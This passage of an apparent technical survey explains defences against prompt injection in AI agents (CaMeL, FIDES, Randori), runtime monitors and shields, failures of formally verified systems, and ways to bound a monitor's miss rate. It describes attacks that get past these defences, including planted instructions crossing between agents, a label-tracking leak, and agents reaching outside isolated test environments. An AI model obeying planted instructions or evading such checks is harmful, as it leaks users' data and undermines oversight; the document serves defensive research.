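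*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent must find Bob's email address in a message channel and tell him about a meeting. CaMeL uses two language models. The privileged model reads the user's request but none of the messages, and writes a short program that fetches the messages, asks the other model for Bob's address and emails him about the meeting. The quarantined model reads the messages and returns an address, but it cannot use any tools. If someone has posted an instruction to forward the whole channel to a stranger, only the quarantined model reads it, and the program is already written, so the instruction cannot add a step.

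The attacker may still trick the quarantined model into returning a false address. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each use of a tool, a short function written for that tool, called a policy, checks the labels. A policy might block messages to any address that came from an untrusted source, even if the address really was Bob's.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, propose a more flexible design called FIDES, in which the planning model goes on choosing actions as it works. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. If the planner needs to know whether an email asks for a meeting, a quarantined model can answer yes or no. A policy may accept that answer as a basis for action, because an attacker who controls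 it controls only one bit. (Twenty such answers could still pick out one of a million messages.)

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines CaMeL's main guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means that the agent follows a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text may influence which branch the agent takes, but it cannot add a branch. For secrets, FIDES aims at a property called explicit secrecy, which means that for any given sequence of steps, changing the secret data changes nothing an outsider can observe. The outsider may still learn something from which steps the agent takes. For example, if the agent emails the bank only when the balance is low, the email itself reveals the low balance.

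Both guarantees hold for any wording of the injected text, including wordings nobody has tried. They depend on the user being trustworthy, the labels being right, and the agent being able to act only through the program that checks the labels.

### What the tests add

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack (workplace chat) environments, with attacks hidden in the data. Costa and colleagues found 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent and none on FIDES with its policies switched on. However, they had labelled as untrusted exactly the data that at least one attack in the benchmark used. A company must choose its labels without a list of future attacks.

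In a version of AgentDojo by Peters-Gill and colleagues, OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any protection. They warn that this may reflect the attacks in the benchmark rather than general robustness. By the rule of three, 949 clean runs support an upper bound of about 0.3% on the attack success rate, and only for attacks like those tested. An agent protected by CaMeL could not score better, so the reason to trust it more has to come from the argument about its design. The tests are still useful for finding places where the program departs from that design.

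They also show how many tasks an agent can still complete. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks and compared it with their own agent, Randori. The table gives completion rates without attacks. The figures from Costa and colleagues are averages over the four environments.

| Agent and model | Tasks | Policies off | Policies on | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
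| Ordinary agent, GPT-4o | All | 84% | 42% | Costa and colleagues |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | All | 61% | 50% | Costa and colleagues |
| CaMeL, Claude Haiku 4.5 | All | not reported | 51% | Nikolaou and colleagues |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | Banking | 67% | 38% | Garby and colleagues |
| CaMeL, MiMo-v2.5 | Banking | 71% | 38% | Garby and colleagues |
| Randori, GPT-5.2 | Banking | always on | 75% | Garby and colleagues |

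The banking figures are rough because there are only 16 tasks. The 95% interval for CaMeL's 38% is 27 points either way, but the loss is clearly large. Some of it comes from models that handle the restrictions badly. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model, FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. On another benchmark, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL without any policies lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest.

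Even a better model cannot complete tasks that the policies forbid. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in an untrusted file, a strict policy has to block the payment. Randori completes more tasks partly because its planner may "endorse" chosen data, declaring in advance that it will treat them as trusted. Two of 1,296 attacked runs of Randori succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to follow a file's payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) calls tasks of this kind the deepest open problem for such defences. The usual remedy is to ask the user to approve the action, but a user who sees fifty requests a day may start approving them without reading them.

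Control-flow integrity can offer little protection when a user asks an agent to follow instructions in a file. In one run of CaMeL with its policies off, the user asked the agent to follow such instructions precisely, so the privileged model wrote a program that read each instruction and used whichever tool it named. The attacker could then choose any action without adding a branch, because the program already had a branch for each one.

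### Leaks that the labels miss

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks secrets. CaMeL blocks a program that emails an outsider only when the customer's balance is above a threshold, but it can fail to block a roundabout version of the same program. In that version, two variables, rich and tmp, both start as true. If the balance is above the threshold, the program sets tmp to false. If tmp is still true, it sets rich to false. Finally, if rich is still true, it sends the email.

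The program sends the email exactly when the balance is above the threshold, and in that case it skips the step that would change `rich`. CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when the program changes it, so `rich` stays public and the email passes the check. The leak is harder to exploit because the privileged model would have to write such a program, but the policy was supposed to hold for any program.

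To exclude such gaps, Garby and colleagues built an interpreter with a machine-checked proof. Roughly, the proof establishes that secrets cannot affect the probabilities of public outputs, except by affecting whether the program finishes. Secrets can also leak through timing, and according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses*, CaMeL's developers concluded that their system is vulnerable to side-channel attacks.

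Other successors check the agent's program before it runs. TACIT, which *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) compares with CaMeL, has agents write in the programming language Scala and uses the compiler to reject code that could pass classified data to a file or the network. CaMeLoT translates the program into a finite-state machine and checks it against rules about the order of events, such as "get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network". In one test, a user told the agent to skip the approval because time was short. CaMeLoT rejected the resulting plan, but a simplified CaMeL accepted it because CaMeL trusts the user, so its rules about untrusted sources did not apply.

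### A simple controller that takes over

A company can keep money away from a payment agent, but an AI system that flies a drone has to control the motors. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture for cases like this, so that engineers could run new control software without having to trust it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for machines that use large AI models. The AI system is in control most of the time. When a monitor detects that the machine has reached a boundary, a simpler controller that engineers have verified takes over.

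Suppose a drone must stay above 50 metres and cannot descend faster than 10 metres per second. The monitor checks the height every half second, and the simple controller can slow the descent by 4 metres per second squared. The drone can fall 5 metres before the next check and another 12.5 metres while it brakes, so the boundary has to be at 67.5 metres or higher. A monitor that waited until the drone reached 50 metres would detect the danger too late to keep it above the limit.

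The calculation assumes nothing about the AI system, which may be badly trained or under an attacker's control. The monitor still has to work, but comparing a height with a number is much easier than judging whether an AI system is behaving well. The height sensor must also be accurate, the AI system must be unable to disable the switch, and the simple controller must have the braking power assumed in the calculation. Zheng and colleagues use tests to calibrate the switching thresholds, so that part of the argument may rest on the absence of failures in testing.

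For many software agents, the simple controller only has to stop the agent. For example, a payment agent sends no more money once it is stopped. But stopping an agent halfway through moving a hospital's patient records may leave doctors without them, so its designers have to plan a safe way to finish or undo the job.

### Shields

A Simplex monitor lets the AI system do anything until the machine reaches the boundary. A shield instead checks every action in advance and permits only those after which the system can still stay safe. The monitor for the car approaching an obstacle did the same, using a formula that people had derived. If the environment has finitely many states, a computer can work out the permitted actions from a model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues applied this method to learning agents in 2018.

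For example, a warehouse robot uses one unit of charge at every step, whether it moves or waits, and must never run out away from its charger. The computer crosses out every state in which the robot is away from the charger with no charge. Then it crosses out the states from which every action leads to one already crossed out, such as being two steps from the charger with one unit left. It repeats this until it finds no more. In every remaining state, the robot has at least as many units of charge as steps to the charger.

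The shield permits any action that leads to one of the remaining states. A robot that has ten units of charge left and is eight steps from the charger may move one step farther away, but then it must head straight back. The AI system can choose any permitted action, regardless of how it learned to choose.

The guarantee holds only if the warehouse behaves as the model assumes. If a worker blocks the aisle for a single step, a robot with nine units of charge left and nine steps to go will run out before it reaches the charger. A shield that allows for up to three blocked steps on each trip must keep three units in reserve, which shortens every trip. Modelling more of the warehouse also makes the calculation harder. Twenty distances and 20 levels of charge give 400 states, but adding the positions of ten other robots, with 20 possible places each, raises the number to about 4 × 10¹⁵.

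Control barrier functions do a similar job for quantities that vary continuously. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes them for laboratories in which AI systems run experiments. Suppose a vessel must stay below 100°C, and the controller limits heating to a tenth of the remaining gap to 100°C per minute. At 80°C the AI system may heat the vessel by 2 degrees a minute, and at 95°C by half a degree. If it requests 5 degrees a minute at 80°C, the controller reduces this to 2, which is the smallest change that satisfies the rule. The temperature can approach 100°C but never reach it.

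This also depends on the model. If the chemical reaction itself adds one degree a minute that the model omits, the temperature can climb to nearly 110°C. It can also reach 110°C if the controller recalculates the limit only every 15 minutes, because a rise of 2 degrees a minute from 80°C adds 30 degrees in that time. *Safe-SDL* notes that laboratory equipment receives commands at intervals, and adds a procedure that simulates and checks each command before the equipment carries it out.

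### The configuration assumed and the one installed

In July and August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported that agents had reached outside systems during tests that were supposed to be isolated. An agent cannot reach the internet from a test environment with no connection to it, but this structural guarantee does not hold if the installed environment has a connection that engineers overlooked. A developer who relies on the guarantee therefore has to inspect the installed system, and again after every change. Testing helps because a single successful connection shows that the environment is not isolated.

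The installed system may also contain more agents than the guarantee assumed. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and an orchestrator gave instructions to both. The user asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague named Julie. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address as well.

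The database agent and the orchestrator both correctly treated the planted text as untrusted data. But the orchestrator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction as part of a trusted request and added the email to its plan. Each agent's own guarantee held, but the system still leaked the data.

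Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that this weakness is general. If a system has at least two such agents that can pass results on in the ordinary way, and any tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let those data shape an agent's plan. To prevent this, they give each agent separate inputs for instructions and data, and have the interpreter keep tool results out of the instructions. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and never with the separate inputs. Every attack that got past the individually protected agents did so by crossing from one agent to another.

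### The work of writing the rules

People have to write the policies and decide what each label means. For email, Costa and colleagues treat the sender and recipients as the permitted readers, though they note that someone may have shared the email more widely. CaMeL's privileged model writes its program before it can see any results, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to document the exact format of every tool's output. Nikolaou and colleagues could fully express 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies as rules to check in advance. Some of the others depend on facts that nobody knows until the agent acts, such as who can read a shared file at that moment.

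The restrictions also use computing time. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts both designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen. It reports an overhead of 1.88 times the tokens of an unprotected agent for the CaMeL version and 29.6 times for the FIDES version, which calls the planner at every step.

Even a careful author can write a rule that is too loose. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to change the user's password if a recent transaction looks suspicious. In a test by Costa and colleagues, the agent judged a transaction suspicious from its amount, without reading the description, and changed the password. The policy allowed this because the amount was trusted data, even though the agent had barely investigated.

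### Harm through permitted channels

An agent can do harm with the actions it is allowed to take. A sandbox restricts what a program can reach, but *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the sandbox permits email, an attacker can still get sensitive data out in a plausible message. CaMeL's labels can stop some of these messages, but only if the policies cover them. Clicking on a cookie notice is also an ordinary action, and the check that *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* proposes struggled to tell fake notices from real ones.

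The text an agent writes for its user is the hardest channel to restrict. If an agent summarises a supplier's emails, an attacker who can write one of them may be able to make the summary empty or false. For example, an employee might read in the summary that the supplier has a new bank account and make the payment herself, although the agent has only produced the text it was asked for. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* says that CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude this kind of harm from their goals.

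A chatbot with no tools can also cause harm without an attacker, by giving someone the wrong dose of a medicine. The company cannot remove the chatbot's ability to answer without removing the product, but it can limit which answers the chatbot gives. A pharmacy might restrict its chatbot to 200 answers that a pharmacist has approved. The chatbot could then never invent a dose, but it could still answer a parent's question about a child with the approved dose for an adult.

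## How verified systems have failed

The pharmacy's chatbot could give a child an adult's dose without breaking any of its rules. Aircraft systems have failed in a similar way, by doing exactly what their specifications required.

### Rules that were wrong

On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their instrument displays temporarily went blank. Littlewood and Rushby trace this to a monitor that checked whether an avionics bus, a channel that carries data between the aircraft's computers, was working. The monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and therefore as a sign of a faulty bus. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor raised an alarm, which triggered an automatic reset of the bus and blanked the displays.

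The monitor followed its specification when it raised the alarm. A proof that its code met the specification would have been valid, but the displays would still have gone blank. The rule probably worked well in ordinary flight, so tests based on ordinary flights would have found no false alarms. The rule failed in a violent upset, when the pilots most needed their instruments.

In February 2005, an Airbus A340 (G-VATL) was flying from Hong Kong to London when two of its engines flamed out. The tanks feeding those engines were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the transfer of fuel between tanks, and the one that seemed healthier was active. Both had known faults. The active computer could no longer send data over the bus, so it computed the right commands but the pumps never received them.

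Another computer measured the fuel levels independently and generated a warning when they were low. But the computer that passes warnings to the crew ignored this warning unless both pumping computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, because a working pumping computer had more sensor data and could judge the fuel levels better. The crew declared an emergency and landed at Amsterdam. The investigators recommended that the independent computer always be able to trigger the warning.

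Littlewood and Rushby do not describe either aircraft's monitor as formally proved. They argue that a proof against the same requirements would have helped little, because safety-critical software usually meets its requirements already, and the mistakes are often in the requirements themselves. They recommend taking a monitor's rules from the safety argument for the whole system. For the A340, such a rule could state how fuel should be distributed among the tanks, and a monitor applying it could have raised the alarm much earlier. For Flight 903, they doubt that a better rule was possible with the data available. They suggest changing the bus instead, for example by adding checksums, which are extra digits that reveal corrupted data.

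They also argue that a rule matches the danger better on some occasions than on others, so an assessor has to measure the match as a rate. Suppose a monitor provably raises an alarm whenever its rule applies, but the rule applies in only 99% of dangerous situations. Statement (c) is then true if "forbidden" means whatever the rule describes, but the monitor still misses the other 1% of dangerous situations.

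### Faults next to the proof

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers, using a protocol meant to keep the copies consistent. Such protocols are notoriously hard to implement correctly. In more than eight months of searching, the researchers found no mistakes in them, but they found 16 bugs elsewhere.

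| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols | 0 | |
| Shim layer, which connects the proved code to the network and the disk | 11 | A server erases its old backup before it has safely written the new one |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool accepts an incorrect program after the operating system sends it a signal |
| Specifications | 2 | An assertion tests the wrong variable, so it is always true |

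Nine of the 11 bugs in the shim layer could make a server crash or hang. The bugs also allowed something similar to prompt injection. Verdi used line breaks to separate commands but did not check for line breaks in users' text. A user requesting an item could therefore hide a second command in the item's name, and the server would carry out both.

One of the crashes occurred in code generated from a proved program. When a server fell behind, a function in Verdi listed the entries the server had missed. The function called itself once for each entry, and each call used some stack memory. If the server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the stack memory ran out and the function crashed. The proof did not cover the function's memory use.

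IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once. The program filtered out duplicates, but Fonseca and colleagues switched the filter off by changing seven lines, and the proof still passed. The developers replied that they had known about this and did not count filtering duplicates as part of the property they had proved. A company using such a system for payments might still wrongly assume that the proof ruled out paying a bill twice.

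Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that automates this trick. It disables parts of a program and checks whether the proof fails, as it should. The developer of the payment monitor could do the same by deleting its check for negative amounts. If the proof still passed, she would know that the specification did not cover negative amounts.

The faulty connecting code, specifications and tools typically came to only a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of the trusted base, so developers can test them thoroughly. Fonseca and colleagues' tests of these parts detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Their sample was small, though, and all three systems were research prototypes. The researchers also concentrated on the systems' source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs elsewhere in the trusted base.

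*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a similar, more recent case. The tester ran a fuzzer, a program that runs another program on huge numbers of unusual inputs, on a verified version of the data-compression library zlib written in the language Lean. In 105 million runs, the fuzzer found no memory faults in the application code, but it found two bugs outside the part covered by the proofs. One, in the runtime that supports Lean programs, was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory.

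In July 2026, the proof checker itself failed. Someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel, the part that checks every proof, accepted it, and so did an independent checker. Three days later, a programmer traced the false proof to a bug in the kernel.

People had good reason to examine that proof closely, because a disproof of the Collatz conjecture would have been major news. A false proof that a payment monitor keeps to its limit would attract much less attention. This matters if AI agents write the proofs, because an agent that keeps trying until the checker accepts a proof might exploit a bug in the checker, even if nobody intended it to.

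### Proofs that covered only part of a system

In 2011, Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported the results of testing C compilers, including CompCert, the compiler with a machine-checked proof. They wrote a program called Csmith to generate random C programs, then compared the results from different compilers. A compiler whose result differed from the rest was probably wrong. They found bugs in every compiler they tested and reported 325 in all.

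One bug made CompCert miscompile a function that checks whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that is always 0 or 1. The check should always succeed, but it failed in the compiled program, which compared the numbers as if they could not be negative. In 32-bit arithmetic, that turns −1 into 4,294,967,295. This bug and five others like it were in CompCert's front end, which reads the source code and which the proof did not yet cover. A similar bug could make the payment monitor accept negative amounts, even though its developer had proved that the source code rejects them.

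Yang and colleagues also found two cases in which CompCert produced instructions containing numbers too large for the 16 bits available. CompCert's model of the processor left out this limit because its designers expected the assembler, the next program in the chain, to catch the error. The assembler did, so the gap caused no wrong results.

The proved part of CompCert did much better. Yang and colleagues found no bugs in its middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster, though they had found bugs in those stages of every other compiler they tested. Partly in response to their reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011 Yang and colleagues had used about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and its development version was the only compiler in which they could not find an error that produced wrong results.

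NASA's Deep Space 1 probe shows what can happen when nobody extends the analysis. The probe carried the Remote Agent, an experimental AI system that planned and carried out its own tasks. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how researchers analysed part of its software in 1997, before launch. They used a model checker, a tool that explores every state a model of the program can reach. They first had to reduce about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, which took 12 person-weeks. Each version of the model then took at most 20 seconds to check.

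The analysis found five errors, including one in a program that checks for problems and then sleeps until something changes. If a change occurred after the program decided to sleep but before it was asleep, the program missed the change and went to sleep anyway. The researchers suggested preventing any interruption between the decision and the sleep.

The Remote Agent took control of the probe on 17 May 1999. About 20 hours later, engineers noticed that it had not carried out a command. Two parts of the software were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The cause was the same kind of error that the researchers had found in 1997, but in a part of the program they had not analysed. The engineers interrupted the experiment, and the rest of the spacecraft kept working normally. They had designed the probe so that a single command could disable the Remote Agent completely.

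More than 300 hours of testing on the ground had not revealed the error. By the rule of three, 300 hours without a failure support an upper bound of one failure per 100 hours. At that rate, the chance of a failure within 20 hours would be 18%, so the testing was weak evidence that the flight would go well. The true rate in flight may have been even higher, because the failure occurred under conditions the testers had not anticipated.

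The 1997 analysis was a feasibility study outside the probe's formal qualification, and it did not prove that even the part it examined was correct. The researchers had simplified the program informally and limited the number of tasks in the model, so the model could have omitted some of the program's errors. After the flight, a separate team that had no contact with the engineers debugging the probe read the code, picked out a suspicious piece, modelled it, and found the deadlock with a model checker.

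### What the proofs achieved

In their searches, Fonseca, Yang and their colleagues found far fewer faults in proved code than elsewhere. Teams that write proofs may be more careful than others, which would explain some of the difference. But Yang and colleagues believed that they had also tested compilers by some of the strongest teams, and those all had bugs in the stages where they found none in CompCert. This is a good reason to think that the proofs helped, though it shows only that a long search found no bugs in those stages of CompCert.

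According to Malhotra and colleagues, the developers of the software for Paris Métro Line 14's driverless trains replaced unit testing entirely with proof, and report no faults since the line opened in October 1998. By the rule of three, 28 years without a fault would support an upper bound on the fault rate of about one every nine years. Anyone who expects the software to do better than that is relying on the proof as well as the record. An independent count of faults would be useful, since this one comes from the developers.

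Malhotra and colleagues also describe a system that tells crews whether a helicopter can safely land on a moving warship. Its team completed roughly 150 proofs about the specification and 9,000 about the code, and found that proof caught faults more efficiently than the tests they ran alongside it.

Malhotra and colleagues report that engineers analysed the software that moves the A340's control surfaces and showed that it was free of arithmetic and memory faults. The emergency on G-VATL, an A340, came from the fuel system and a rule about which computer to trust, so a search for arithmetic faults would not have found its cause.

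### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

All these proofs were about software, but some researchers hope to prove that an AI system will not cause certain kinds of harm in the world. Tegmark and Omohundro argued in 2023 that provably safe systems were the only way to control artificial general intelligence. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues set out a framework called "guaranteed safe AI".

The framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification as long as the world behaves as the model describes. The proof may show only that the probability of harm is below a stated limit, not that it is zero.

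Fulton and Platzer's proof about the car approaching an obstacle already has this form. Its world model is a set of equations for speed and braking, and its specification is that the car never hits the obstacle. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI want similar proofs for much more complicated settings, such as a proof that a DNA synthesis machine cannot make dangerous pathogens.

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took up this approach in 2024 with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple. The programme set out to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to check what other AI systems were about to do, in areas such as running an electricity grid. A grid is a relatively favourable case because engineers designed it and already have equations for the flow of power. They have no comparable equations for the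 people who use the electricity, so a gatekeeper would have to allow for a wide range of demand.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In 2024, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs of this kind would not protect people against the most serious threats from AI in the near future, partly because some of the relevant properties are too hard to specify. For example, a developer would struggle to specify that a chatbot never produces misinformation, because even a true statement or a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, and the developer cannot know where a user will post the chatbot's answer.

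Other harms are easier to name but too complicated to model. Dickson argued that to predict what a new virus would do to a person, scientists would have to simulate years in the life of a human body, which has an estimated 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one cell, which the researchers chose because it was unusually simple. Scientists would also need detailed measurements of the body at the start of the simulation. Mapping about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

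Dickson compared this with the use of proofs for spacecraft. Engineers used a verification tool to check the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they did not try to prove that the landing would succeed. He noted that about half of all missions to Mars had failed, and cited an estimate that software accounted for about 20% of the risk. If perfect software removed that risk and changed nothing else, the failure rate would fall only from about 50% to 40%.

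He also asked how a machine's owner could know that it was the one described in the proof, since somebody might have changed a circuit or left a secret way in. Anthropic and OpenAI had a simpler version of this problem in 2026, when their supposedly isolated test environments turned out to be connected to the outside.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) raises similar objections in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests programs on randomly generated inputs, and he supports formal verification as one method among several. He argues that even a small model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Even with a proof about a world model, he adds, somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather researchers examine the possible threats directly.

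Defenders of guaranteed safe AI have a good reply to the objection about DNA, which is to guarantee only that a machine will refuse to make any sequence on a list of known pathogens. This doesn't require predicting the effects of every possible sequence on the human body. A developer could plausibly prove that the machine checks sequences against the list correctly, because that task is well defined. But the guarantee doesn't cover unlisted pathogens, and it might not stop a customer who orders harmless-looking fragments from several suppliers and joins them together, much as an agent might split a forbidden payment into small ones.

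A crude model can also support a valid proof, as long as its errors are on the side of caution. Fulton and Platzer needed only an upper limit on how strongly the wind could push the car, not a prediction of the wind itself. Engineers can often find such limits for brakes and motors, but nobody knows a useful limit on how a reader might respond to a chatbot's answer.

The objection about size is weaker if the proof concerns the AI system's actions instead of its parameters. A shield can keep a warehouse robot from running out of power without anyone analysing the network that chooses its movements. But the proof still depends on the model of the warehouse being right. Malhotra and colleagues recommend that developers list the assumptions behind a proof and monitor them while the system is running, but monitoring may detect a false assumption too late, as with the car on ice.

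Hatfield-Dodds considers another proposal, to use AI to write verified software instead of building generally capable AI systems. He likes the idea of such software but doubts it could replace those systems, because machine learning will remain better at some tasks. Users could also turn an AI tool into an agent with a short loop that asks the tool for the best action, carries it out and asks again. A proof about the tool's answers would not cover the effects of those actions.

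### What is left for people to do

Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI itself to help overcome the difficulties of verification. Dickson agreed that it would probably help write proofs, but he thought the greatest difficulties came earlier, in modelling the world and deciding what to prove. Recent work on cryptographic software supports both views.

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports that an AI agent called CryptoProver wrote all the proofs for a library in 11.4 hours. The library's developers had reported a five-month effort. The paper warns against comparing the two figures directly, because the five months are calendar time and the 11.4 hours exclude everything prepared before the agent started. People had already written the contracts, which state what the library's main functions must do, and decided the order of the proofs.

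The proofs of those contracts show that the library calculates the right results, but not that it keeps secrets from an attacker who measures how long each calculation takes. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports the same limit for another set of proofs, most of them written by AI agents. As with the payment monitor, people still have to decide whether the specification is right and covers the properties that matter.

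*Pre-QED* (2026) tries to save people from writing a separate specification. It starts from a test harness, a short program that developers have already written to run a library on many inputs. It aims to prove that the harness never crashes or fails one of its own checks on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. If the harness compresses a file, decompresses it and checks that the result matches the original, the proof shows that this check succeeds on every input below that size. But the proof covers only the calls the harness makes, so a company whose program uses the library differently cannot rely on it.

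## Combining proofs, tests and remaining doubt

A developer who has proved her payment monitor correct still has reason to doubt it, since the rule may be wrong or the compiler faulty. She may also know from experience how often her AI agent attempts a forbidden payment. Littlewood and Rushby showed how to combine her degree of doubt with this frequency to calculate an upper limit on how often a forbidden payment gets through.

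### The probability of imperfection

The method grew out of work on the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The reactor has two protection systems, and either can shut it down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults, so the requirement was only that it fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and its designers might have claimed that it had no design faults. A regulator would hardly accept that claim as certain, but might accept that it was probably true.

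Littlewood and Rushby call a component perfect if it will never fail critically, however long it is used. Its probability of imperfection is the probability that it is not perfect, which is different from its miss rate. A monitor with a 1% probability of imperfection will most likely never miss anything, but it has a 1% chance of containing a fault, which may cause misses often or very rarely.

Any particular monitor either has such a fault or doesn't, so Littlewood and Rushby define the probability over all the programs that the same development process might have produced for the same task. It is the chance that the process would produce an imperfect one. Because nobody can collect all these programs, assessors have to estimate the probability from whatever evidence they have.

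A proof lowers the estimated probability that a monitor is imperfect. Suppose an assessor initially thinks the payment monitor is as likely to be perfect as not. She expects the proof to succeed if the monitor is perfect, but thinks it would also succeed for one imperfect monitor in 50, because the fault might be in the specification or the compiler. If the proof succeeds, her probability that the monitor is imperfect falls from 1/2 to 1/51, or about 2%. A second proof against the same specification would lower it much less, because neither proof would reveal a mistake in the specification.

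Software is perfect only if it never fails critically, whatever its specification says, so a valid proof does not guarantee perfection. Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for simple and thoroughly analysed software, but admit that nobody has experience in assessing them. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs around three verified systems, which is a reason for caution, although some would not count as critical. If the final tests reveal a critical failure, Littlewood and Rushby would have the developer replace the whole component.

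### The product bound

Suppose the agent attempts forbidden payments at a rate of f a year, and the monitor's probability of imperfection is q. A forbidden payment gets through only if the agent attempts it and the monitor misses it. A perfect monitor misses nothing, so this can happen only if the monitor is imperfect. For any short period of length t, then,

P(a forbidden payment gets through) ≤ P(the agent attempts one, and the monitor is imperfect).

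The monitor's faults have been there since its developers finished it, and they don't affect what the agent attempts. The two events on the right are therefore independent, and their joint probability is the product (f × t) × q. Dividing by t gives

rate of undetected violations ≤ f × q.

If the agent attempts ten forbidden payments a year and the monitor has a 1% probability of being imperfect, at most 0.1 of those payments get through per year on average. But if 100 companies each had a monitor produced by the same process, we would expect 99 of them to lose nothing, while the last might lose all ten payments every year.

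The bound is pessimistic because it is calculated as if an imperfect monitor missed every attempt, when such a monitor would usually catch most of them. But this means the assessor doesn't have to know how often an imperfect monitor fails, or on which attempts.

An opponent can make the two events dependent. Littlewood and Rushby wrote about reactors and aircraft, where a fault in the monitor does not make dangerous events more frequent. But a fraudster who discovers a fault in the payment monitor may make 1,000 attempts a year instead of ten. The calculation then has to use the rate of attempts against a faulty monitor, which gives 1,000 × 0.01, or ten undetected payments a year. A company that expects opponents should therefore use the highest rate of attempts it thinks possible.

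### Why miss rates do not multiply

Two text monitors could both miss harmful requests in an obscure dialect. Suppose 1% of harmful prompts are in that dialect, and each monitor independently misses 10% of those but catches all other harmful prompts. Each monitor then misses 0.1% of harmful prompts, and multiplying the two rates gives a joint miss rate of one in a million. The actual joint rate is 1% × 10% × 10%, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as high.

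The general formula for the probability that both miss is

p₁ × p₂ + Cov,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. Cov, the covariance, measures how far the prompts that are hard for one monitor are also hard for the other. In the example it accounts for 99% of the total. A developer can calculate it only if she knows how difficult each kind of prompt is for both monitors, which she seldom does.

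The product bound needs no such term, because whether the monitor is imperfect does not vary from one demand to the next. If the agent attempts a payment that is unusually hard to recognise as forbidden, the monitor is no more likely to be imperfect. The bound also already assumes that an imperfect monitor misses everything, so hard cases cannot make the bound worse.

### Doubts that affect both components

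In practice the assessor has only beliefs about the two figures, though we have so far treated them as known exactly, and the same doubt may raise her estimates of both. Suppose a reactor has a complex protection system A, which fails on a fraction p of demands, and a simple one B, which has probability q of being imperfect. If the assessor sees A fail in testing, she may wonder whether the engineers understood the requirements, and that should make her less confident in B too.

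For example, she may think it equally likely that the engineers understood the requirements well, in which case p = 0.0001 and q = 0.001, or badly, in which case p = 0.0019 and q = 0.019. She should multiply p by q in each case and then average the two products, which gives about 1.8 in 100,000. Multiplying the average p, 0.001, by the average q, 0.01, would give only 1 in 100,000.

Littlewood and Rushby handle this with a separate term, C, for the probability that a fault affects both components. Such a fault might be in a shared sensor or in a requirement that everyone misunderstood. They make the pessimistic assumption that the system then fails on every demand, so

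P(the system fails on a demand) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p × q.

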